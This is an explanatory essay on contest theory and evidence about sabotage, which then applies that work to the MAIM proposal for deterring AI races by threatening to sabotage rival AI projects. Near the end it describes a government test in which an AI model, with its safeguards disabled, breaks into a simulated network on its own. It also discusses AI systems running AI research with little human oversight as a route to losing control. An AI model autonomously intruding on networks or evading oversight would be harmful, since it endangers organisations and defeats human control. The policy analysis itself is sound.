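# Sabotage in contests and tournaments as a model for disrupting rival AI projects

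## The basic model: Lazear on prizes and sabotage

A competitor for a single prize can raise its chance of winning by improving its own performance or by damaging a rival's. Since the 1980s, economists have studied which of these a sensible competitor would choose, mostly in the case of employees competing for a promotion. A state or company that wants to be first to build the most capable AI faces the same choice, since it can spend on its own project or on holding back someone else's. Some strategists now want states to threaten sabotage to deter one another from bidding for AI dominance.

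### Terms and the general payoff

A contest is a competition for a prize in which contestants use up resources they don't get back, even if they win. Elections, lawsuits, patent races and wars are all examples. A tournament is a contest in which the contestant with the highest output wins the prize, as when workers compete for a promotion. Productive effort uses resources to raise a contestant's own output, and sabotage uses them to lower a rival's output or chance of winning.

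Sabotage in this sense covers far more than breaking machines. In *Sabotage in Contests*, a survey of the economic literature, Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015) mention the National Cash Register Company, which in the 1890s employed salesmen to follow rival firms' salesmen from shop to shop and talk customers into cancelling their orders. They also mention Microsoft engineers who withheld information from colleagues under a system that ranked staff against each other. In their account, sabotage differs from spite or punishment because the saboteur expects a material gain from it.

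The prize gap is the difference between what the winner and a loser receive. A contest success function is a formula that turns everyone's efforts into each contestant's chance of winning; a common one divides a contestant's own effort by the total effort of all contestants. With these terms Chowdhury and Gürtler write a contestant's expected payoff as:

expected payoff = loser's prize + (chance of winning × prize gap) − cost of effort and sabotage

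Everyone receives at least the loser's prize, so only the gap is at stake once the contest has begun. A contestant adds sabotage until its marginal gain equals its marginal cost:

(rise in the chance of winning from one more unit of sabotage) × prize gap = cost of that unit

The same rule applies to productive effort. The cost of sabotage includes the work of carrying it out and hiding it, plus the expected punishment if someone finds out. If even the first unit of sabotage costs more than it brings in, the contestant does not sabotage. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no one gains by changing only their own choice, so every contestant in equilibrium satisfies these conditions.

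A wider prize gap raises the marginal gain and normally raises sabotage too. Chowdhury and Gürtler point to an exception, a 2003 model by Kong-Pin Chen in which sabotage doesn't depend on the gap, though only under very restrictive assumptions about production and costs.

### Lazear's case for a smaller gap

The economist Edward Lazear's model of sabotage builds on an earlier theory that did not include it. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, Lazear and Rosen (1981) asked why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, even though the person's skills do not. They argued that the president's salary is a prize that motivates the people still competing for it. In their two-worker model, output is effort plus luck. Each worker raises effort until its marginal cost equals the prize gap times the probability density of the noise difference at zero.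 That density measures how likely the two are to be so close that a little more effort decides the winner. Equal workers work equally hard, and each wins half the time. A wider gap always increases output, and a firm stops widening it only because the extra effort would cost workers more than the extra output is worth.

On that theory, it is hard to see why a firm would deliberately bring the wages of winners and losers closer together. Yet personnel managers often recommended this because they thought equal treatment keeps workers on good terms. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, did not find that reason obvious, since better workers may resent having their pay held down. His own explanation starts from the fact that firms often reward workers relative to one another. A worker whose pay depends on rank gains from a colleague's bad year as well as from their own good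 one. The prize that motivates people to work harder therefore also gives them a reason to stop helping colleagues, hide information and do outright damage.

Narrowing the gap between prizes weakens the motives both to work and to sabotage. This compression is efficient if the firm gains more from the fall in sabotage than it loses from the fall in work. Lazear's main result is that some compression is efficient among workers whom the firm compares with one another. Amegashie (2013) notes in *Sabotage in Contests*, another overview of the field, that productive effort also falls, so output may rise or fall. The policy is most likely to help in organisations where people already do each other a lot of harm.

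Lazear also distinguished aggressive workers ("hawks"), who find sabotage easier in his model, from the rest ("doves"). As Amegashie reports the argument, a firm that promotes people for beating their colleagues will fill its upper ranks with hawks, so it may do better to pay senior managers for their own results than for outperforming one another. Sorting hawks from doves beforehand is difficult because, as Chowdhury and Gürtler note, citing the same Lazear article, workers have no incentive to choose the contest designed for their type.

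The damage hawks do depends heavily on the cost function. *Treatment of Hawks and Doves* (Tachibanaki and Takeuchi, 2004) largely follows Lazear's model but uses its own cost functions, under which sabotage costs hawks less than work does. Two competing hawks then destroy more than they produce. When a hawk competes with a dove, net output is exactly zero, but only because the assumed costs are symmetric.

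Lazear also suggests keeping rivals apart. Amegashie retells his example of the telephone company AT&T, which before its break-up usually chose its president from the heads of its subsidiaries. It seldom chose someone from head office, where sabotage among the candidates appeared to be more common. The example is limited evidence, because it covers only one firm and running a subsidiary is also good practice for running the parent. The reasoning behind the remedy is stronger. Distance makes sabotage harder without changing the reward for work, so a firm that can separate its candidates can reduce sabotage without sacrificing effort.

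### A worked illustration

The numbers in this example are not Lazear's own. Two equal rivals each produce output equal to their own productive effort e, minus the other's sabotage s, plus noise. Effort and sabotage together cost each of them e²/2 + 3s²/2, which makes sabotage three times as expensive as the same amount of work. A unit of output is worth 1. The density of the noise difference at zero is 0.1, so for a contestant in a close race one more unit of either activity adds about ten percentage points to the chance of winning. Setting marginal gain equal to marginal cost gives

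0.1 × prize gap = e

0.1 × prize gap = 3s

If sabotage is impossible, the best prize gap is 10. Each rival then puts in effort e = 1, the level at which a further unit of effort would cost exactly what it is worth. The surplus (the value of output minus the cost of producing it) is 1/2 each. The table compares this with the case where sabotage is possible, with all figures given per contestant.

| Sabotage possible? | Prize gap | Productive effort | Sabotage | Net output | Cost | Surplus |
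|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Yes | 10 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Yes | 5 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

A prize gap of 10 now yields no surplus, the same as offering no prize. Halving the gap halves both effort and sabotage and recovers a third of the original surplus, the most that any gap can recover. In every row each rival wins half the time, so sabotage gives neither an advantage. But neither would gain by stopping alone. At a gap of 10, a contestant who gave up sabotage would save 1/6 in costs but lose about three percentage points of winning chance, worth 1/3.

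The best gap depends on how costly sabotage is. If it costs nine times as much as work, the best gap is 8. If it costs the same as work, the best gap is zero, because each unit of effort the prize induces comes with a unit of damage. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite a 1991 paper by Robert Drago and Geoffrey Turnbull that advises against running a tournament when sabotage is a serious threat. *Contests with multiplicative sabotage effect* has a similar result in a different model, where the optimal pay difference shrinks as sabotage becomes more effective and grows as it becomes more costly.

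All of this assumes that the contestants' output is valuable. Lobbyists competing for a government favour may produce nothing of value to anyone else, and Chowdhury and Gürtler observe that sabotage can then leave society better off by discouraging them. Lazear's remedy also requires someone with the power to set the prizes, as an employer can in a firm but nobody can in a war.

### When sabotage displaces work

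In the illustration, a prize gap of 10 leads to the same productive effort whether or not sabotage is possible, so sabotage adds damage without reducing that effort. This is because the two activities have separate costs. Amegashie's overview covers the opposite case, where cost depends only on the sum of effort and sabotage, as it would if both took time from the same working day. One more unit of either activity then has the same cost and the same effect on the chance of winning, so the prize gap determines the total but not how it is split. That total equals the productive effort the contestants would make if sabotage were impossible, so each unit of sabotage replaces one unit of productive effort.

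Diverting effort into sabotage lowers output twice, because each contestant produces less and then loses some of that output to the rival's sabotage. With the same prize gap of 10 but a cost of (e + s)²/2, each contestant's total effort, e + s, is 1. If a third of that goes into sabotage, productive effort drops to 2/3 and the rival destroys another 1/3, leaving net output of 1/3, half of what it would be with separate costs.

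In these models, a bigger prize still increases productive effort, or at least total effort. Amegashie (2012), in *Productive versus destructive efforts in contests*, found a case where a bigger prize stops increasing productive effort. Two players first choose how much to sabotage each other by raising the other's cost of effort, and then compete with productive effort alone. When the prize is small, neither player sabotages, and productive effort grows with the prize. Once the prize passes a threshold, productive effort stays flat and all further effort goes into sabotage.

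A small example, again not from the paper, shows how this can happen. Each player's chance of winning is their share of total productive effort. A unit of effort initially costs 1, and each unit of sabotage costs 1 and raises the rival's cost per unit of effort by 1. With a prize of 2, each player puts in half a unit of effort and no sabotage. With a prize of 4, each puts in one unit of effort, still without sabotage, and comes out 1 ahead on average. With a prize of 40, each still puts in one unit of effort but also buys nine units of sabotage, which raises the rival's cost per unit of effort to 10. Each spends 19 for an even chance at 40 and again comes out 1 ahead on average, because sabotage and the higher cost of effort use up the entire gain from the larger prize.

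The order of moves and the assumption that sabotage works by making effort harder for the rival both matter here. Amegashie notes that in Lazear's framework and most of its successors, productive effort and sabotage both keep rising as the prize grows.

### Evidence on the size of the prize

Workplace data on sabotage are scarce because people who sabotage colleagues don't usually record it. Drago and Gerald Garvey surveyed Australian employees in the 1990s and found that they were less willing to help colleagues where the gains from promotion were large. Withholding help is related to sabotage but milder, and the survey relied on self-reports about a delicate subject. Most of the better evidence comes from laboratory experiments and sport.

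Harbring and Irlenbusch (2005), in *Incentives in Tournaments with Endogenous Prize Selection*, ran tournaments among groups of four and found that productive effort and sabotage both rose with the winner's prize. But a larger winner's prize also raised total pay, so people could have been responding to either the prize gap or the total. Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, separated the two. They put 336 students in Bonn and Erfurt into fixed groups of one "principal" and three "agents" for 30 rounds. In each round the principal chose the total pay (300 or 600 units of laboratory money) and the prize gap (0, 48, 96, 144 or 192). The agents then chose how much effort (0 to 100) and sabotage (0 to 50) to exert. Sabotage cost more than effort and lowered the output of both other agents. Each agent's output also included random noise of up to 60 units in either direction,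 and the agent with the highest output won.

For purely money-minded players, the equilibrium effort is 14 at the smallest positive gap and 56 at the largest, and the equilibrium sabotage is 4 and 16. The students moved in the predicted direction but by less:

| Change per extra unit of prize gap | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Productive effort | 0.292 | 0.110 |
| Sabotage | 0.083 | 0.041 |
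| Net output | 0.125 | 0.030 |

In the basic version of the experiment, average effort rose from 24.9 under flat pay to 37.9 under tournament pay, but sabotage nearly doubled, from 5.7 to 11.0. Net output, the last row and the one an employer would care about, rose only from 13.6 to 16.0. Raising total pay while holding the pay gap fixed increased effort but not sabotage, so the gap seems to be what causes the sabotage.

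The model predicts no sabotage under flat pay, because there is nothing to win, yet the average was 5.7. Gary Charness and colleagues later also found sabotage when they paid people a fixed wage and only told them how they ranked. Some people will apparently pay to pull others down even without a prize, so eliminating the gap between prizes may not eliminate sabotage.

Principals seem to have anticipated that tournament pay would encourage sabotage. They offered it in about 85% of cases when Harbring and Irlenbusch removed the option of sabotage, against 59% when sabotage was possible. When the four players could send each other messages, groups often settled on high flat pay in return for hard work. Average sabotage fell from 9.5 to 4.4, and output rose from 15.4 to 34.7. The effects on effort and sabotage had disappeared by the final round, when there was no further cooperation to protect.

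Spanish football offers a test with professionals and real stakes. In 1995 the league raised the reward for a win from two points to three to encourage attacking play, while a draw still earned one point and a defeat none. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta (2005), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, compared teams before and after the change, using the same teams' matches in a competition with unchanged rewards as the control. Teams attacked more but also sabotaged more. Scoring did not change on balance, and attendance suffered. Teams that were ahead brought on defenders, scored less and allowed their opponents fewer attempts at goal.

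The behaviour of leading teams fits the marginal rule well. A team that let a lead slip to a draw lost one point under the old system and two under the new one, so stopping the opponent became worth more. *The effect of incentives on sabotage* (del Corral, Prieto-Rodriguez and Simmons, 2010) found that after the change leading teams were more likely to commit offences that get a player sent off. A red card is a fairly clear sign of sabotage. The number of defenders, which Garicano and Palacios-Huerta also used, is a weaker sign because a team can defend well without harming anybody. Harbring and Irlenbusch complain more generally that field studies must rely on such indirect measures of effort and damage.

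## How many rivals there are, and which one is attacked: Konrad and Chen

In Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment, each act of sabotage lowered the output of both rivals at once. Most sabotage outside the laboratory targets a single rival. With three or more contestants, the saboteur then has to choose which rival to attack, and the others benefit from the damage without contributing to it.

### The dispersion effect

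*Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests* (2000), by the economist Kai Konrad, models lobbying as a contest in which interest groups compete for a political decision. Each group can spend money on ordinary lobbying, such as producing information that supports the policy it wants, or on sabotaging a particular rival, for example by spreading damaging information about that rival's proposal.

A group that lobbies harder keeps the whole benefit. If it weakens one rival instead, the remaining rivals' chances of winning rise too. As Amegashie explains, Konrad called this the dispersion effect, and it makes sabotage a public good for everyone except the victim.

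The size of the effect is easy to calculate when contestants are equal and each one's chance of winning is its share of total effective effort (the effort that remains after sabotage). Suppose there are n contestants, each with effective effort x. Removing a small amount d from one rival has these approximate effects:

victim's loss of winning chance = (n − 1)d / (n²x)

gain to each of the others = d / (n²x)

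The saboteur therefore gains 1/(n − 1) of what the victim loses, which is all of it with two contestants, half with three and a fifth with six. If it had instead added d to its own effort, its chance of winning would have risen by (n − 1)d / (n²x), which is n − 1 times as much as from sabotage. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, when everyone starts with ten units of effective effort.

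| Contestants | Victim's loss from one unit of damage | Saboteur's gain | Gain from one more unit of own effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.63 | 2.63 | 2.38 |
| 3 | 2.30 | 1.15 | 2.15 |
| 6 | 1.41 | 0.28 | 1.37 |

In a contest with n contestants, sabotage is worthwhile only if destroying a unit of a rival's effort costs less than about 1/(n − 1) as much as adding a unit of one's own. With six contestants, it must cost less than about a fifth as much. If even the first unit of sabotage costs something, nobody sabotages once the number of contestants passes some threshold, which is why Konrad describes sabotage as a "small number" phenomenon.

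With few contestants, though, sabotage can raise total spending and the share of the prize's value that the competition uses up (the dissipation rate). In the earlier example, two contestants competed for a prize of 40 and raised each other's cost of effort. Each spent 10 on effort and 9 on sabotage, so together they used up 38 of the 40. If sabotage were impossible, each would still spend 10 on effort, and together they would use up only half the prize.

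Suppose a third contestant joins and all three choose effort and sabotage at the same time. Total spending would rise from 20 to about 27 if sabotage were impossible. With sabotage, it falls slightly, from 38 to 37, because each contestant cuts its sabotage from 9 to about 3.4. Adding contestants normally raises total spending, but Amegashie notes that Konrad showed it need not do so when sabotage is possible.

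There is little evidence on whether sabotage declines as the number of rivals grows. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite a 2008 experiment by Harbring and Irlenbusch in which the size of the tournament made no difference. But sabotage in that experiment hurt every opponent, so the experiment did not test Konrad's argument, which depends on bystanders sharing the benefit.

Kong-Pin Chen showed in 2005 that a firm can discourage sabotage among its employees by also considering outside candidates for a promotion. Working harder improves an employee's chances against every candidate, including the outsiders, whom employees can't sabotage.

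### Why the strongest contestant attracts attack

Among equal contestants, it makes no difference which rival a saboteur picks. Chen (2003), in *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments*, studied employees of unequal ability and found that the more able ones suffer more attacks. As a result, the most able may not have the best chance of promotion.

The economist Martin Shubik had found something similar in 1954 in the "truel", a duel among three people. The best shot isn't necessarily the most likely to survive, because both opponents have reason to shoot at that person first. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe an extreme case in tournaments, where a contestant is sure that one rival will beat all the others. The contestant then only needs to beat that rival, so money spent on damaging anyone else is wasted.

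The argument also holds when the outcome is less certain. Münster (2006), in *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation*, modelled a tournament among at least three contestants who know one another's abilities. To win, a contestant must beat everybody, so damaging one rival helps only if the saboteur also beats the rest. Suppose that, given its own luck on the day, a contestant has a 40% chance of beating a strong rival and an 80% chance of beating a weak one, and that destroying a unit of either rival's output raises its chance of beating that rival by one percentage point. Damaging the strong rival then raises the chance of beating both by 0.8 points (1 × 0.8). Damaging the weak one raises it by only 0.4 points (1 × 0.4), because the strong rival often wins anyway.

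(The two extra percentage points need not be equal, as they are in this example. Münster needs a mild technical condition on the noise in output, which most of the commonly used distributions satisfy, to make sure that the strong rival is always the better target.)

In one version of the model, the effect is so strong that ability no longer affects a contestant's chance of winning. Suppose that each unit of sabotage destroys one unit of output, and that a saboteur's costs depend only on its total sabotage, not on how it is divided among rivals. If everybody sabotages everybody else in equilibrium, all contestants must have the same chance of winning. Otherwise a contestant could improve its own chance, at no extra cost, by moving a unit of sabotage from a rival with a lower chance to one with a higher chance. With two able contestants and one weaker one, all three can have the same chance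 even if effort and sabotage cost the weaker one two and a half times as much.

That result requires every contestant to attack every other. If one contestant is far better than the rest, the others all concentrate their sabotage on that contestant, who may still be the favourite. Complete equality is also harder to reach in a large field, where the dispersion effect makes sabotage less attractive. But in all of Münster's equilibria, rivals sabotage a contestant with higher expected output at least as much as one with lower expected output.

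In the same version of the model, equal chances of winning can leave the ablest contestants worse off, because they still work harder. If output equals effort and the cost of effort rises with its square, someone who can work at half the cost of a colleague will do twice as much work and bear twice the total cost. Münster shows that the ablest may foresee this and all stay out, so that the tournament is certain to select one of the least able. If the cost of effort rises steeply enough, however, higher ability leaves a contestant better off. The organiser can also pay people to take part.

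Contestants can also become targets because they are vulnerable. Münster considers contestants who differ in how much damage a unit of sabotage does to them. If two of them behave in the same way, rivals direct more sabotage at the more vulnerable one, who is less likely to win. When everybody sabotages everybody, the tournament in effect selects the person who is best at withstanding sabotage, who may not be good at the job.

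### How the target depends on the model

Chen and Münster agree that more able contestants attract more sabotage, but they add up the damage differently. In Münster's model, the harm one saboteur does does not depend on what the others do. In Chen's, as Münster describes it, damage depends on the total sabotage against the victim and rises more slowly as that total grows. If damage were the square root of total sabotage, for instance, the first four units would destroy two units of output and the next five would destroy only one more.

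Münster gives this as the reason why the contestant with the highest expected output in Chen's model does not always suffer the most sabotage. The two models also treat ability slightly differently. Chen's contestants differ in how good they are at sabotage as well as at work, and those who are good at work relative to sabotage suffer the heaviest attacks. This is another reason why his most able workers can lose. In the comparable version of Münster's model, only ability at work determines how much sabotage a contestant suffers.

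Changing the rule that picks the winner can remove the reason to attack the leader rather than another rival. Suppose three contestants have effective efforts of 5, 3 and 2, and each one's chance of winning is again its share of the total. The weakest starts with a 20% chance. Removing one unit from either rival raises this to 2/9, or 22.2%, because both attacks reduce the total by the same amount.

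The answer changes if an attack destroys a fixed proportion of the victim's effort. Removing 20% of the leader's effort takes away one unit and raises the weakest contestant's chance to 22.2%, while removing 20% of the second contestant's effort takes away 0.6 units and raises it to 21.3%. The leader is now the better target because the same attack destroys more effort, which is a different reason from Münster's. If the leader were better protected, so that an attack destroyed only 10% of its effort, the second contestant would be the better target.

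Who gets attacked also depends on how prizes are awarded. Chowdhury and Gürtler discuss a model in which every contestant except the last wins a prize. Saboteurs in this model target the weakest rival, because they only need someone else to come last.

In the models so far, all the contestants choose at the same time. In *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments*, Gürtler and Münster (2009) have three players compete over two rounds. In each round, a player can take one step forward at no cost and can also push one rival back a step at a small cost. Everyone sees the positions after the first round, and whoever is in front after the second wins, with ties broken at random.

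A small lead going into the final round is a liability. If one player is one step ahead of two tied rivals, there is an equilibrium in which both rivals push the leader back and the leader is certain to lose. A leader who is two steps ahead wins half the time. With a lead of three steps or more, nobody sabotages, because the leader will win whatever the others do.

Players who start level can foresee this. In the equilibrium that Gürtler and Münster emphasise, none of them takes even the free step forward in the first round, because whoever did so alone would become the target. In another equilibrium, they all step forward together. Gürtler and Münster consider it less plausible because it breaks down if players reliably attack whoever is ahead.

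Early in a race, the weakest player can be the target instead. If two players start level and a third starts one step behind, the two leaders may concentrate their first-round sabotage on the third, because falling another step back can put that player out of contention and leave only two contestants.

Rivals may also sabotage weaker members when teams compete. In *A Note on Sabotage in Collective Tournaments*, Gürtler (2005) considered two teams, each with one abler and one less able member. He assumed that each member's extra effort adds less and less to the team's output, and that each member's effort makes the other's more useful. Under these assumptions, all the sabotage falls on the less able members.

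In his example, team output is √x₁ + √x₂ + kx₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the two members' efforts and k is a positive number that measures how much they depend on each other. Suppose the efforts are 5 and 2. Removing one unit of effort from the stronger member reduces output by about 0.24 + 2k, whereas removing one from the weaker member reduces it by about 0.41 + 5k. A saboteur should therefore target the member whose lost effort would reduce output most, which here is the weaker one.

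### Evidence on who gets attacked

Judo has unusually detailed records of both rule-breaking and ability. Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter (2012), in *Sabotage in Tournaments: Evidence from a Natural Experiment*, studied all 1,422 fights at the 2007 and 2009 World Championships. They counted minor penalties as sabotage, since referees give them for things like bending back an opponent's finger to break a grip. After a rule change in 2009, a fighter's first minor penalty no longer counted against them. The share of fighters with no penalty fell from 66.3% to 42.3%, and the average number of penalties per fighter rose from 0.46 to 0.99.

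Lower-ranked fighters committed more of these offences, and higher-ranked fighters suffered more of them. This fits the idea that abler contestants attract more sabotage, but it doesn't test Chen's or Münster's explanation, because a judo fighter has only one opponent to attack. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a different explanation that works with two contestants, in which the weaker one gains less from honest effort and so turns to sabotage. Some of the penalties are for passivity or excessive defence, which may be a result of being outclassed rather than sabotage.

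Experiments with three contestants match the theory more closely. Chowdhury and Gürtler summarise one from 2013 in which players who were leading at the start of the final round suffered more sabotage than the others. This prospect discouraged people from working hard early on, as Gürtler and Münster's model predicts. When the experimenters kept the intermediate results secret, early effort rose. In another experiment, by Christine Harbring and colleagues, strong contestants sabotaged one another more than they sabotaged weak ones. Revealing who had committed the sabotage reduced it.

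The largest body of evidence comes from Threadless, a website that runs weekly T-shirt design contests in which designers rate one another's entries anonymously. Riedl, Grad and Lettl (2024), in *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities*, analysed 38 million ratings by about 75,000 designers in 511 contests. They tested whether designers gave the lowest score, zero stars, more often when they had their own entry in the contest.

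To separate sabotage from honest criticism, the study compared each designer's ratings in weeks when they had entered the contest with their ratings in weeks when they hadn't. It also compared competitors' ratings of a design with ratings of the same design by designers who weren't competing. On average, competing made designers slightly less likely to give zero stars. But the most skilled designers became up to about six percentage points more likely to give zero stars to other highly skilled designers, and were lenient with those who posed little threat.

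Prize money seems to have been part of the reason competitors gave zero stars. When Threadless doubled the prize from $500 to $1,000 in 2005, their probability of doing so rose by 2.2 percentage points relative to that of designers who weren't competing. Riedl and colleagues estimate that without sabotage a different design would have come top in 12% of contests.

The average contest had 407 entries, so by Konrad's reasoning a designer could expect almost no benefit from marking down a single rival. But doing so takes one anonymous click and has almost no downside for the designer, apart from any guilt. A large field protects contestants only when the downsides of sabotage outweigh the small gain.

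The best designers did not leave either, though Münster's model suggests they might. For each additional standard deviation of estimated sabotage, the least skilled fifth of designers became 16% less likely to enter the next contest, while the most skilled fifth became 12% more likely. Riedl and colleagues suggest that skilled designers found the fierce competition engaging. These estimates are less direct than the rest, since nobody can tell for certain which zero-star ratings were sabotage.

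## The proposal to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage

In the models so far, a contestant sabotages a rival to win. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) instead proposes using the threat of sabotage to discourage anyone from trying to win outright. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. The paper considers what states will do when a rival seems close to building superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

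The proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state tries to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. The threat of sabotage is meant to deter states from trying, because a state that expects to lose its project has less reason to start an all-out race.

### How MAIM would work

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state should fear a rival's superintelligence whether or not the rival can control it. A rival in control could develop weapons nobody else can match, and might even neutralise other countries' nuclear forces. If the rival loses control, the AI itself threatens everyone's survival. Promises don't remove either danger, and Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that an American promise of peaceful use would not reassure Russia. Even a country's allies would have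 reason to worry about an AI that its makers might not control.

A state that wants to stop a rival's AI project would begin with espionage. It could then interfere covertly, so that the rival's AI turns out worse than expected, and later move to open cyberattacks. Physical attacks on data centres are among the most severe steps, and Hendrycks and colleagues think they would probably be unnecessary. As a last resort, the state could threaten things unrelated to AI.

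Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default regime because they expect states to threaten sabotage without any treaty. States would do this to protect their survival, and they already have the means. Hendrycks and Khoja note that advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that a state can't easily put them underground. They describe security at most AI companies as lax, and they think a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a company could otherwise use to stay ahead.

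Without rules, frightened states might attack too early or too hard, and the rest of the proposal tries to prevent that. States would tell each other which kinds of project they would not tolerate, and agree to use mild interference before severe. They would improve their cyberattack capabilities so that they don't have to use missiles, and build large data centres far from cities. They would also avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals could take for a drastic escalation. Eventually, inspections and checks on the location of chips would replace some of the spying.

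In an FAQ, Hendrycks and colleagues say that they are describing a deterrence dynamic and do not advocate attacks. In their April 2025 critique, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney found it hard to tell whether MAIM was a prediction or a recommendation. A defender of the proposal replied in a comment that it was both, and agreed that the MAIM paper could have been clearer. The prediction is that states can cripple each other's projects and have reason to, and the recommendation is that they should keep those projects vulnerable to attack as the technology changes.

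The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear power that attacks another can expect to be destroyed in return. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, including a clear red line, visible missiles and a near-certain counterstrike, and argue that MAIM lacks or may lack each of them. Hendrycks and Khoja consider this the wrong test because nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to disable a project before it is finished, which they liken to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The threat can therefore work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage.

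That reply answers the objections about attributing an attack and being able to retaliate, but not the others. A state that plans to act first still has to find the project, know when to act and do enough damage.

### Seeing the project and choosing the moment

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that states could reliably find a dangerous project. A developer might spread its computing over many sites or hide some of it. Even if outsiders can see the project, they may not be able to tell how capable the AI is. Jason Ross Arnold made a similar case in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles. Tests of what AI can do are imprecise and often wrong.

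Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say that this is true of a race to superintelligence with or without MAIM. They add that intelligence agencies will spy on foreign AI projects anyway, and that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections. This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM causes the danger, but it is weaker support for the claim that MAIM brings stability, because the inspections that would make the threat safer come only after states have begun to rely on it.

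A state that can see a rival's AI project still has to decide when the project has gone too far. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing" problem, because each advance is small and none is as unmistakable as a missile launch.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research and development entirely on their own, rather than assisting people as they do today. Such a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. It is also a likely way to lose control, since AI systems would be designing their successors with little human oversight.

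The trouble is that full autonomy would arrive gradually, and the process has already begun. Rendall and colleagues argue that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering, and that this may be an early stage of the same feedback loop. A rival would have to judge from outside when humans had stopped making important contributions.

Two other critics question the timing for opposite reasons. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, worries that a recursion could take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give it months or years, and that inspections could support an earlier line if necessary. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, instead predicts in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that progress will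 come in a thousand small steps, unevenly spread across fields, with no single moment at which one side gains total dominance. On that view, there would be plenty of time for an attack but never an obvious occasion for one. MAIM is best suited to a change that is abrupt enough to recognise but slow enough to interrupt.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said exactly how destructive, yet no one has taken down the American power grid. States could start with vague lines and clarify them in talks. If talks failed, a mild act of sabotage would show the rival that it had crossed one. This would be risky, because the rival might mistake the warning for the start of a larger attack.

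### How much an attack would achieve

An attack would have to delay a project long enough to matter. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a developer can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere. Mazarr thinks neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja put more weight on how expensive and concentrated the hardware is. In their view, MAIM only needs to delay dangerous projects for some years, until states can agree on a more stable and verifiable system.

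The evidence on cyberattack has changed a lot since that exchange. In December 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute published results from a test in which OpenAI's models had to find and exploit a route through a simulated company network on their own (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The network, called Zero Energy, had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience.

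The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the result is weaker evidence of what ordinary users of the public model could do. This matters less for a state, which could use its own model without such safeguards. It matters more that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A leading AI company would have people and software looking for intruders, and it could use similar models to find its own weak points first.

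Breaking into a network is also only the first step in sabotage. An intruder who damages a company's files may delay it by only a few days if it has good backups, or much longer if the damage goes unnoticed. The test strengthens the claim that breaking in takes few resources, at least where nobody is defending the network. But it did not measure delay, so it does not show whether a cyberattack could hold up a large project for a year.

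In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But the attacks were part of a wider conflict, and neither host country has nuclear weapons, so the bombing is weak evidence of whether China or the United States would strike the other's data centres.

The threat of sabotage might not deter a state even if the attack would be effective. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on MAIM, argued that a state loses about as much by stopping its own project as by having it sabotaged. It loses the programme either way, so it may as well continue and hope to succeed. Abecassis likewise doubted that sabotage would harm a determined rival enough to deter it.

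Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat could push a state to switch to less dangerous methods, such as keeping people in charge of AI research, instead of stopping or carrying on as before. A state that pressed ahead regardless would have to spend heavily on protection, which would leave less for research. It would also reveal its intentions, and others could then justify harsher measures. This answers the objection only if rivals would tolerate the less dangerous project, because the state has no reason to switch if they would sabotage that too.

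### Whether the threat is believable

Wildeford and Delaney observe that countries treat AI training as normal and legitimate, and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. To carry out the threat, a government would have to be highly confident that a rival's AI was about to become decisive, and then risk a war over it. They also cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. China might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war.

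This is much the same American threat that Hendrycks and Khoja use to show that vague red lines can work, but here it weakens their argument. If it has protected the power grid, it may protect an AI project from sabotage too.

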